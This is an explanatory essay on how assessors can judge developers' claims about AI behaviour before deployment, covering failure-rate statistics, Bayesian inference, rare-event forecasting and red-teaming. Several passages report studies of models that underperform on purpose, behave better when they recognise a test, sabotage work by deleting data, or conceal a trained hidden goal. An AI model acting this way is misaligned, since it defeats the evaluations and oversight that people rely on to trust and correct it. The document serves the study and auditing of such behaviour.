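# Judging claims about what an AI system will do before it can be observed

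## What is being claimed, and who has to judge it

Companies that build AI systems (developers) make claims about how those systems will behave before anyone has used them. A developer may state that a new chatbot cannot help a novice make a weapon, or that an automated assistant will leave confidential files alone. These are ex ante claims, meaning that they concern behaviour nobody can yet observe in use. Someone else, the assessor, has to decide how far to believe them. Assessors include evaluators, who run tests, as well as regulators and courts.

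Engineers have long made claims about how something will behave before anyone can observe it. An engineer can calculate a bridge's load limit from the dimensions of its beams and the strength of its steel, and a second engineer can check the calculation. Engineers can do something similar with conventional software. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes how this works in aviation. The certification standard requires developers to trace requirements through the whole life of the software, inspectors can read the code, and a function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours of operation.

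A learned system gives an inspector much less to work with, because its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules its makers wrote. A large language model consists of billions of numbers that training adjusted until the outputs fitted, with no written rule among them such as "do not delete the client's files". Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, conclude that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, and sometimes not even then. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who called predicting a model's abilities before training "a fun guessing game". The assessor therefore has to rely on evaluations, which are tests run on the system under chosen conditions and scored by a fixed rule.

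### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Claims about an AI system can concern its capabilities, meaning what it can do, or its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an AI system that assigns staff to jobs. The system may be able to find the most productive allocation but still keep giving people unsuitable work because of a bias about age or gender. Tests that don't involve age or gender would miss this bias.

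The two also need different mathematics. Item response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations, models success on a task as

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

where $\theta$ is the system's capability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the steepness of the change from failure to success, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More capability never hurts. With a propensity, too much and too little can both hurt, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

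$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the propensity, $b_l$ and $b_u$ mark the edges of the band in which the system does well, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a timid system and a reckless one both choose badly. In tests on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either did alone.

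Instruments for measuring propensities are still rough. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) published test items for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power. For each item, a language model had to work out which levels of the propensity would lead to the right answer. It recovered the intended range exactly for 30.5% of about 8,400 items, and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. According to the law firm BCLP, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already names capabilities (such as offensive hacking) and propensities (such as "lawlessness") as separate sources of systemic risk.

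An assessor can refute the claim that "the model cannot write working malware" with one demonstration, but one incident doesn't refute a claim about how often something happens. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that an unlikely outcome can follow a well-founded forecast, and that a correct prediction can rest on bad grounds. So one accident in the first week, or none, doesn't show whether the developer was right about how often accidents would happen.

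### From "safe for office work" to a claim someone can test

Suppose a developer wants to sell a software agent, a program in which a language model plans a series of steps and carries them out through tools such as email and file storage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a warning that such agents may show behaviours that are hard to anticipate before deployment, and a recommendation to fit release criteria to their autonomy and to the sensitivity of their work. The developer's brochure reads "our agent is safe for office work". Nobody can test that. After some pressing, the developer offers this instead:

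> Version 1 of the agent, with its email, calendar, file and terminal tools and its permission filter switched on, will take an unauthorised action in at most 1 in 100,000 tasks that office staff give it. We make this claim with 95% confidence, and it holds for six months or until we change the model, the tools or the filter.

This is a propensity claim, since the agent is clearly able to send an email that it should not send. The wording specifies the behaviour, the system boundary, the conditions of use, the rate, the period of validity and the confidence. If any of these were missing, the developer could say the claim was right whatever happened, often without intending to mislead.

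If an agent forwards a spreadsheet to a colleague who had no access to it, one scorer may record helpful initiative and another a leak. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, two or three such disputes decide the result, so the parties need a written rule before testing starts. The rule could define an unauthorised action as any step that sends, changes or deletes data, or spends money, beyond what the user's instructions and the employer's permissions allow. It also has to state whether an attempt counts if the filter blocks it.

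The system boundary matters because the model is only one part of the system. If the developer tests with the filter on and a customer switches it off, the test results are for a different product from the one the customer is using. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU code, duties apply to models, but risk assessment should also cover the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable.

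Leaving out the conditions of use does more subtle damage, because the same average can hide very different patterns of failure. A drawing in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows six self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads, another does badly in fog, and two fail in no pattern that a simple predictor could pick up. Suppose that 1% of the agent's test tasks involve the terminal and that every failure occurs there. If the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the rate on terminal tasks is 1 in 1,000, and a firm that buys the agent for server maintenance will see failures at a hundred times the rate it expected. The conditions should also specify whether they include attackers, such as outsiders who hide instructions in an email for the agent to read. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their certificates.

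A claimed rate of unauthorised actions has to specify its unit, because if a typical task takes 50 actions, "1 in 100,000 actions" means roughly 1 in 2,000 tasks. Someone with the authority to accept the rate also has to do so. At 200,000 tasks a day across all customers, this rate would mean about 100 unauthorised actions daily, and no test can establish whether that is tolerable. Levy and Perl compare the decision to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility, and they want a public authority to fix the number before anyone starts measuring.

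If a claim has no period of validity, a developer can keep quoting last year's result for this year's model. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update and every change in the domain of use. Someone must also be able to check the claim while it is in force, which requires counting tasks as well as accidents. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) recommends planning the evidence together with the claim, because information about exposure and operating conditions may be unrecoverable if nobody collected it from the beginning.

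A claim about a failure rate also needs a confidence level, because an agent can pass a test by luck. An agent that takes an unauthorised action in 1 of every 500 tasks on average would still get through 1,000 tests without one about 14 times in 100. If a developer claims 95% confidence, its test procedure must pass an agent worse than the claimed rate at most 5 times in 100. The figure to compare with the claim is the upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at that confidence level.

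### Whether the test matches the claim

A well-worded claim can still rest on the wrong test. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, proposes three questions: what exactly is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match? The brief distinguishes a criterion, which can be measured directly (accuracy in arithmetic), from a construct, which cannot ("intelligence"). Accurate arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator but does little to support the claim that it is intelligent. Similarly, a high score on Mathematical Olympiad problems does not establish expert-level mathematical reasoning.

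"Safe for office work" is a construct. The developer's revised claim is close to a criterion, which is the main reason to prefer it. But the tests may still not match the claim, for example if the developer ran them in a mock office with ten tidy folders and no impatient colleagues.

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, set out what has to be true for the match to hold. Their subject is dangerous capabilities. A developer lists the ways its model could cause harm, designs proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, tries to get the model to do them, and treats failure as evidence of safety. That inference needs three assumptions, which developers seldom spell out:

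- The evaluators thought of every relevant route to harm, including routes that the system might find and they would not.
- A system that fails the proxy task cannot do the real one by some other path.
- The evaluators drew out the system's full ability. A poor choice of prompts or tools can hide it, and so can a model that underperforms on purpose.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify all three where the worry is human misuse, since evaluators can then ask what a malicious person would be able to find. They see no way at present to justify the second and third for harm that a system causes on its own initiative, and they expect the first to be very difficult to justify. The agent belongs to this harder case. Its developer must have anticipated the kinds of unauthorised action that occur, and must assume that the agent doesn't behave better because it recognises a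 test (evaluation awareness, discussed in a later section).

Claims about a model that does not exist yet depend on seven assumptions. Three are the assumptions above, applied to future threats and to "precursor" abilities, the milder skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. The other four are that the precursors must come before the dangerous abilities, that the gap in computing power between the two is wide enough for someone to notice, that evaluators track everything that contributes to capability, and that their forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart consider the tracking feasible if developers report honestly. They find no rigorous justification for the assumptions about the order or the gap, and no track record for the forecasts.

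The paper proposes that regulation require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and that high-risk development stop where the justification fails. Taken literally, and given the paper's own verdicts, this would stop much high-risk development now. The paper presents an argument without experiments. Its standard, which covers every route to harm, suits claims that a danger is entirely absent, while a claim that allows 1 failure in 100,000 needs less. But listing the assumptions takes little effort, and the demand to do so applies just as well to the agent.

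### Can testing before release support regulation at all?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, January 2025, later revised) raises a more radical objection. It argues that scientific assurance of AI safety before deployment is impossible with current methods. Every such assurance depends on an inference from seen cases to unseen ones. The inference works in car safety because a causal theory supports it. Physics explains why a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed. When a drug or a car does cause harm, investigators correct the theory and the rules that follow from it. Deep learning, the method behind current language models, has no comparable theory. Models often pass a benchmark (a standard set of test items) by using accidental patterns in the items, and nobody knows which features of a new case will change the output, so a pass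 puts no limit on failures in use.

In one study, researchers took 160 dangerous requests from a published safety benchmark, wrote each in 20 ways that differed only in format, such as capital letters or punctuation, and collected 35,200 answers from 11 language models. For most models, the safety score changed by at least 5% from one format to another, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, by as much as 20%. The models were small by present standards, and another language model scored the answers, so some of the variation may come from the scoring. Even so, the result is a reason to distrust a safety score based on a single format.

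Stanovsky and colleagues also object to relying on a benchmark that represents what users really do, because developers will modify their models until they pass, and the models will then fit the quirks of the benchmark. They would rather have regulators sort uses into two tiers. High-risk uses would require an accountable human in control, whatever the model's scores, and the rest would carry warning labels.

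Their conclusion is stronger than their premises allow. A polling firm can estimate an election result without a theory of why people vote as they do, if it samples at random from the people who will vote. Mukundan and colleagues make a similar point about AI, that prediction does not always require knowledge of causes, though causal explanation and intervention do. An assessor who could draw tasks at random from the agent's future workload could bound its failure rate without understanding the agent. Formatting effects would be part of what the sample measures, and using a fresh sample that the developer has never seen would address the quirks.

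Before release there is no real workload to sample, so the assessor has to use pilot projects, logs from an earlier version or invented tasks, and must argue that these resemble the work the system will be given. The car engineer is better off here because a theory, unlike a sample, applies beyond the cases tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) divides what the assessor must show into three conditions: enough tests to tell signal from noise, test inputs that represent real use, and robustness that extends beyond the particular test items, so that the system hasn't merely learned to pass. The seen-to-unseen argument bears heavily on the last two conditions but doesn't affect the first.

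Levy and Perl offer a statistical reply. Gadi Perl co-wrote both papers, so he presumably considers them compatible. They agree that benchmark scores can lead to unsafe systems being certified. They propose that an authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs. The developer then samples variations of inputs within that range and computes an upper bound on the failure rate, without needing to look inside the model. On networks small enough for an exact count, the underlying method came within 1% of the true figure. However, it assumes that the model's confidence scores follow a normal distribution, which is often false for language models when the variations are typing errors. In one such check the estimates were still accurate, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. The certificate is also invalid for inputs outside the declared range. Their example, an emergency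 braking system, is a proof of concept, and they report no measured failure rate for it.

Another reply is to drop the single number and forecast where a system will work, then operate it only there. This is the idea of "Predictable AI", from the paper with the six cars. A separate predictor estimates the chance of a good outcome before each task, and the region where that estimate is both high and reliable is the system's "validity envelope". A car that fails only in fog, for example, is still useful to anyone who can predict fog. For the office agent, a predictor might let calendar entries through and send anything that deletes shared files to a person. Some evidence supports this partial kind of prediction. The propensities that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. But those tendencies were common, and the researchers had deliberately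 strengthened them with prompts. It is much harder to tell whether the approach works for an event that occurs once in 100,000 tasks.

Some claims fall outside both replies. *Position* (2026), a paper on what behavioural tests can verify, argues that such tests, however many or well done, cannot establish that a model has no hidden objectives. It also argues that methods for examining a model's internal workings are not mature enough to fill the gap alone. The paper limits this argument to claims with the gravest consequences. Its argument is a good reason to notice when a developer moves from claiming "at most 1 in 100,000 office tasks" to claiming "never, under any circumstances".

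### Who decides, and when

An evaluator decides whether the test results support the claim as worded, usually shortly before release, and often has no power to stop the release. A regulator decides whether the claim would be good enough if true, and whether to permit, restrict or withdraw the product. It may do so before release or long after, but only for developers its rules cover. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter of the EU code applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A court usually gets involved later, when someone has been harmed or contests a regulator's decision, and it applies a legal test, such as whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. All three depend on what the developer wrote down and measured at the start. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports 136 provisions on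 evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Few are binding, and the most common arrangement is for developers to assess themselves.

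## How many tests a claimed failure rate needs

To support the claimed rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence by testing alone, the office agent's developer has to run about 300,000 tasks and see no unauthorised action in any of them. The number comes from a short calculation. Suppose the agent takes an unauthorised action in a fraction $p$ of tasks, and that the result of one task has no bearing on the next. The chance that $n$ tasks in a row are all clean is then $(1-p)^n$. The assessor looks for the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

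$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes $n$ tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate $p$ is about $3/n$. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The bound comes from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$ when $p$ is small. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 330. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 such tasks.

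Honest developers can easily fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 200,000, half the claimed rate, gets through 300,000 tasks without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 6 million. So an agent that fails the test may still meet the claim, but the developer hasn't shown it yet.

With one failure, the assessor has to count two ways of doing at least this well, no failures and exactly one:

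$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{4.7}{n}$$

The same reasoning extends to more failures:

| Failures seen | Bound after 300,000 tasks | Tasks needed to support 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 63,000 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 48,000 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 29,000 | 1,051,000 |

The developer must choose a row before testing starts. Suppose it plans to run 300,000 tasks with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and extends the test to 474,000 tasks with one failure allowed. Either plan alone would pass an agent that fails at exactly the claimed rate 5% of the time. Combining them this way passes it about 7.6% of the time, because the agent gets a second chance.

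### Tests that resemble each other

Writing 300,000 office tasks by hand is impractical, so the developer might write 3,000 templates, such as "move my meeting with this client and tell everyone who was invited", and have a program produce 100 variants of each by changing names, dates and files. If the agent handles one variant properly, it will probably handle the other 99 too, so those 99 add less evidence than 99 unrelated tasks would.

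Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. Let $m$ be the number of variants per template and $\rho$ the correlation between results within a template, which is 0 if variants are no more alike than any other tasks and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The tasks are then worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 300,000 tasks are worth $300{,}000 / 10.9$, or about 27,500, and the bound is about 1 in 9,200. That is eleven times weaker than the claim.

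Producing more variants barely helps. With 1,000 variants per template, the developer would run three million tasks, equivalent to about 29,700 independent ones, and no number of variants can raise that equivalent number above 30,000. The developer needs more templates, about 33,000 with 100 variants each. Running the same task several times is an extreme case of the same problem.

The correction is exact for the uncertainty of an average but only approximate for a clean run. A bigger difficulty is that the developer can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because it contains no failures. They would have to estimate it from something more common, such as minor mistakes, and argue that unauthorised actions cluster in the same way.

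### What a clean run predicts

The bound doesn't give the probability that customers will see a failure. For that, the assessor needs Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior (a distribution of belief over possible failure rates) and updates it with the test results. Take a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After $n$ clean tasks, the chance that the next $k$ are also clean is

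$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+k}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+k+1}$$

After 300,000 clean tasks, the chance that the next 10 million are also clean is about 3%, so the chance of at least one unauthorised action is about 97%. At 200,000 tasks a day, 10 million tasks take 50 days. This doesn't contradict the claim, because an agent that only just met it would produce about 100 unauthorised actions in that time.

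The 97% depends heavily on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 1, and gives 83%. Another assessor might think it as likely as not that the agent is faultless, and spread the other half of the belief evenly over all failure rates. For this assessor, the chance of a failure in the next 10 million tasks is about 3 in a million, because the clean run has ruled out almost all the rates in the spread-out half. The result is this low because of the even spread, which was chosen for convenience. Hardly anyone who gives even odds that an agent is faultless really believes that a faulty one is as likely to fail in half of all tasks as in one in a million.

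*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that conservative Bayesian inference addresses the difficulty of getting a prior from an assessor that captures all of their beliefs and nothing else. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. The calculation then finds, among all the priors that fit those beliefs, the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

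If an assessor's only prior belief is that the agent has a 50% chance of being faultless, the worst prior puts the other 50% on a single failure rate, about 1 in 2.4 million. An agent with that rate would pass 300,000 tests 88% of the time and would almost certainly fail somewhere in the next 10 million tasks. After 300,000 tests without a failure, the chance of a failure in those 10 million tasks is therefore 46%, compared with 3 in a million when the other 50% was spread evenly. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst cases of this kind for the probability that software will keep running without failure in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

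The same assessor can say more about the developer's actual claim. For that claim, the worst prior puts the other half of the belief just above 1 in 100,000, and the clean run raises confidence in the claim from 50% to 95%. But an assessor who will say only that the agent is as likely as not to meet the claim learns nothing from any number of clean tests. The worst prior then puts half the belief just below the claimed rate and half just above it, and no feasible test can separate the two. To learn from clean tests, the assessor needs a reason to give some probability to much lower rates. An assessor can reasonably give odds on faultlessness for a short program that a second engineer can read line by line, but it is hard to see what would justify even odds on it for a language model with email access.

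Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, apply the conservative method when test results may depend on each other, with examples from nuclear plants and driverless cars. They find that an assessor needs a minimum level of confidence before testing begins, and that if the assessor starts below it, good results eventually lower their confidence. In some cases a run with no failures is weaker evidence for the system's reliability than a run with a few. This is because an assessor would also expect a very long run without failures if the tests were nearly copies of each other, and a failure among the successes is evidence that they aren't. They also find that assuming independence is sometimes conservative and sometimes not.

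Conservative inference can also guide a gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme for driverless cars called "confidence bootstrapping", in which the operator starts small and expands only as far as a conservative forecast of failure-free operation allows. Each stage without a failure then tightens the forecast for the next. The office agent could likewise start with a few customers. This would limit the harm while evidence accumulates, but the developer would be releasing the agent before having enough evidence to support its claim.

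### Where testing becomes impossible

For the office agent, 300,000 tasks is a large but feasible number. Engineers in other fields worked out long ago that much lower failure rates are too low to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average, or 1.1 million years, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would wait an average of about 114 years to see one failure.

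Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also checked whether a trend could replace long tests. The failure rate falls as programmers find and fix faults, and "reliability growth models" extrapolate that fall. In data from one experimental program, the failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six faults. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these probabilities implies that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the flight standard. Finding just the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

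Testing can take much less time if a system acts rarely in service and testers can run it quickly. If it handles one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 1.3. The office agent partly shares this advantage because the developer can run thousands of copies in parallel on artificial tasks. But Butler and Finelli point out that checking whether each answer was correct often takes longer than running the test. If a person needs five minutes to check each of the agent's tasks, checking 300,000 takes 25,000 hours, or about 14 working years. An automatic scorer is faster but makes mistakes. If it misses a fifth of the unauthorised actions, the number of clean tasks needed rises to 375,000.

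Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached similar limits by the Bayesian route. Starting from a form of complete ignorance about the failure rate, they found that after $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of lasting another $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. A strong prior shortens the test, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on the prior. Someone who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that the system will probably last a million must more or less have believed that at the start.

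Littlewood and Strigini also asked what could justify so strong a prior. One candidate is the developer's record. If a company's method has produced $n$ successful systems out of $n$, and the assessor knew nothing beforehand, the probability that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight successes out of eight give 90%, which is far too low for an aircraft. Combining a good record with a clean test helps only modestly. A repair can also introduce a new fault of any size, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the repaired software for a long time. The office agent's developer therefore can't just retrain it after a failure and delete that failure from the table above. Retraining produces a new version, and the old clean tasks count towards it only if the developer can show that the retraining did no damage elsewhere.

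They suggested designing the surrounding system so that nobody depends on such reliability. They cite a British nuclear guideline that barred safety analyses from assuming that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its makers said. Engineers then had to add separate safety mechanisms. An employer could treat the office agent the same way, by keeping backups and requiring a person to approve payments.

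The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time.

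That calculation assumes a perfect record. To show that driverless cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. The required mileage rises as failures become rarer and as the difference to be detected gets smaller. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so showing that the cars match human drivers on injuries would take only 3.9 million failure-free miles, or about two months. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies "cannot drive their way to safety" and would need other test methods, along with pilot projects and rules that change as evidence comes in.

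The office agent's claim is closer to the injury figure than to the death figure. But suppose the developer promised a failure rate of 1 in 10 million for something worse, such as sending the whole client database to a stranger. Supporting that claim would take 30 million independent tasks without a failure, which is 150 days of the agent's entire expected workload.

### Forecasting from near misses

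The methods so far count failures without measuring how close the system came to failing. Language models let us measure this because they pick each word at random according to calculated probabilities. The same request can therefore produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They measure this probability for a small set of queries and use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

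The method first converts each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for the highest scores, the fraction $S$ of queries above a given score follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is the point where $S = 1/n$:

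$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

(The paper has a minus sign before $b$, which doesn't follow from its previous line.) Converting back gives a forecast probability of $e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$. Suppose that among 1,000 test tasks, the riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the agent take an unauthorised action, and the tenth riskiest has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Extending a line through these two points gives a forecast of about 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000 tasks and 16% for the riskiest of 10 million.

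Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the simpler method. If that 1.7 average covers the same forecasts of which 72% were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

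They also forecast the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each query once, which is closer to the office agent's claim. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. That is accurate enough to help an assessor decide where to look harder, but not to certify "1 in 100,000". The tests also didn't cover the scale that matters most. The larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the smaller ones, and both came from the same source.

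Measuring the elicitation probabilities takes a lot of compute if it means sampling thousands of answers to each query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is also necessary. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely answer, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 random samples.

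To reduce the cost, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, collect its answers, and then correct for the alteration. If $q(x)$ is the altered model's probability of giving answer $x$, $p(x)$ the original's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

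If the alteration made a failing answer 100 times more likely, that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and it matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs access to the model's internals, which an outside assessor gets only if the developer agrees. Harmless rewording of a query could change the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

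*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines how the forecasts of Jones and colleagues go wrong. Using only a few top scores adds noise, which usually makes the forecast too high. Tails that bend where the method assumes a straight line can push the forecast either way. The most dangerous errors come from rare kinds of input that are missing from the test set, because they always push the forecast down. Eleven models were tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, with risk measured as the chance that the reply opens with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all of them.

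If common inputs carry no information about the rare ones missing from the tests, a better forecasting method can't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model so that its worst failures fall on the line the forecast uses. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. It also made leaks much rarer, but only because they had kept the training from improving the forecast by making leaks more likely. In one run without that safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the training needed large sets of scored inputs, including the rare kinds.

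An alarming forecast for the office agent gives the assessor a list of risky tasks to investigate. A reassuring forecast is much less useful unless the developer can also show that its 1,000 test tasks included every kind of task that causes problems.

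## What red-teaming shows and what it leaves open

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system misbehaves. Random tests seldom turn up rare failures. If the office agent takes an unauthorised action in 1 of 100,000 tasks, a random sample of 2,100 tasks has about a 2% chance of containing one. A red team would instead write 2,100 situations designed to provoke unauthorised actions, such as an urgent request for a file that the user has no right to see. The red team is much more likely to find a failure, but its results don't measure how often failures happen.

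### From scope to report

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, rehearsed a full audit at Anthropic. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. The audit also included two versions without sabotage training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions, and a human auditor who didn't know which models were the saboteurs had two hours to study the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly.

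The scope of a red-teaming exercise limits which failures the team can find. The saboteurs misbehaved mainly on Anthropic's own work and looked much like the other two models on most other tasks, so an audit without realistic Anthropic tasks could easily have cleared them. A red team that never gives the office agent a terminal task will find no failures in terminal use. The scope also determines whether the permission filter is on during testing. The filter is part of the developer's claim, and with it off, the team learns only what the model attempts.

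What a red team can find also depends on whether it has only a chat window or can also examine the model's internal activity and training data. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents tried to uncover a hidden goal in a model that researchers had trained to keep it secret. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to their success.

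The same experiment shows that results depend on how much effort goes into the search. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If a developer reports that its red team found nothing, the assessor should ask how many attempts the team made and whether it changed its approach when the early ones failed.

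Grading involves a trade-off between misses and false alarms. Treutlein and colleagues used one automated grader that looked for any flaw that might indicate sabotage, and another that counted only clear signs, such as destructive actions that no mistake could explain. The broad grader also flagged some answers from the harmless models. The strict one never did, but it would overlook sabotage that looks like ordinary carelessness.

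A red-teaming report can obscure failures that the search found. The automated agent's overall summary identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged the other two in its notes on individual conversations, but all five models misbehaved in minor ways, and averaging the scores hid the incriminating conversations. The human auditor found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores. An assessor who receives only average scores can't do that, so the report should include the worst conversations in full.

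### What a found failure proves

Suppose the red team finds a task in which the office agent sends a salary file to the wrong department. The leak proves that such a failure is possible, but it does not refute the claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, because the team chose the task for its difficulty. Treutlein and colleagues make the same point about their audit scores, which are useful for comparing models but mean little as absolute numbers.

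A red team can measure how often the agent fails in a given situation. To estimate the failure rate in use, the assessor also needs to know how often that situation arises, which only data on real use can show. Suppose the agent fails in 1 of 20 repetitions of the salary task. If office staff create that kind of situation in 1 of 10,000 tasks, it contributes 1 failure in 200,000 tasks, half of what the claim allows. If they create it in 1 of 1,000 tasks, it contributes 1 failure in 20,000 tasks, and the claim is false.

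The dispute over tests for "scheming" is largely about how much the failures they find prove. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people intended. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compares research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting them.

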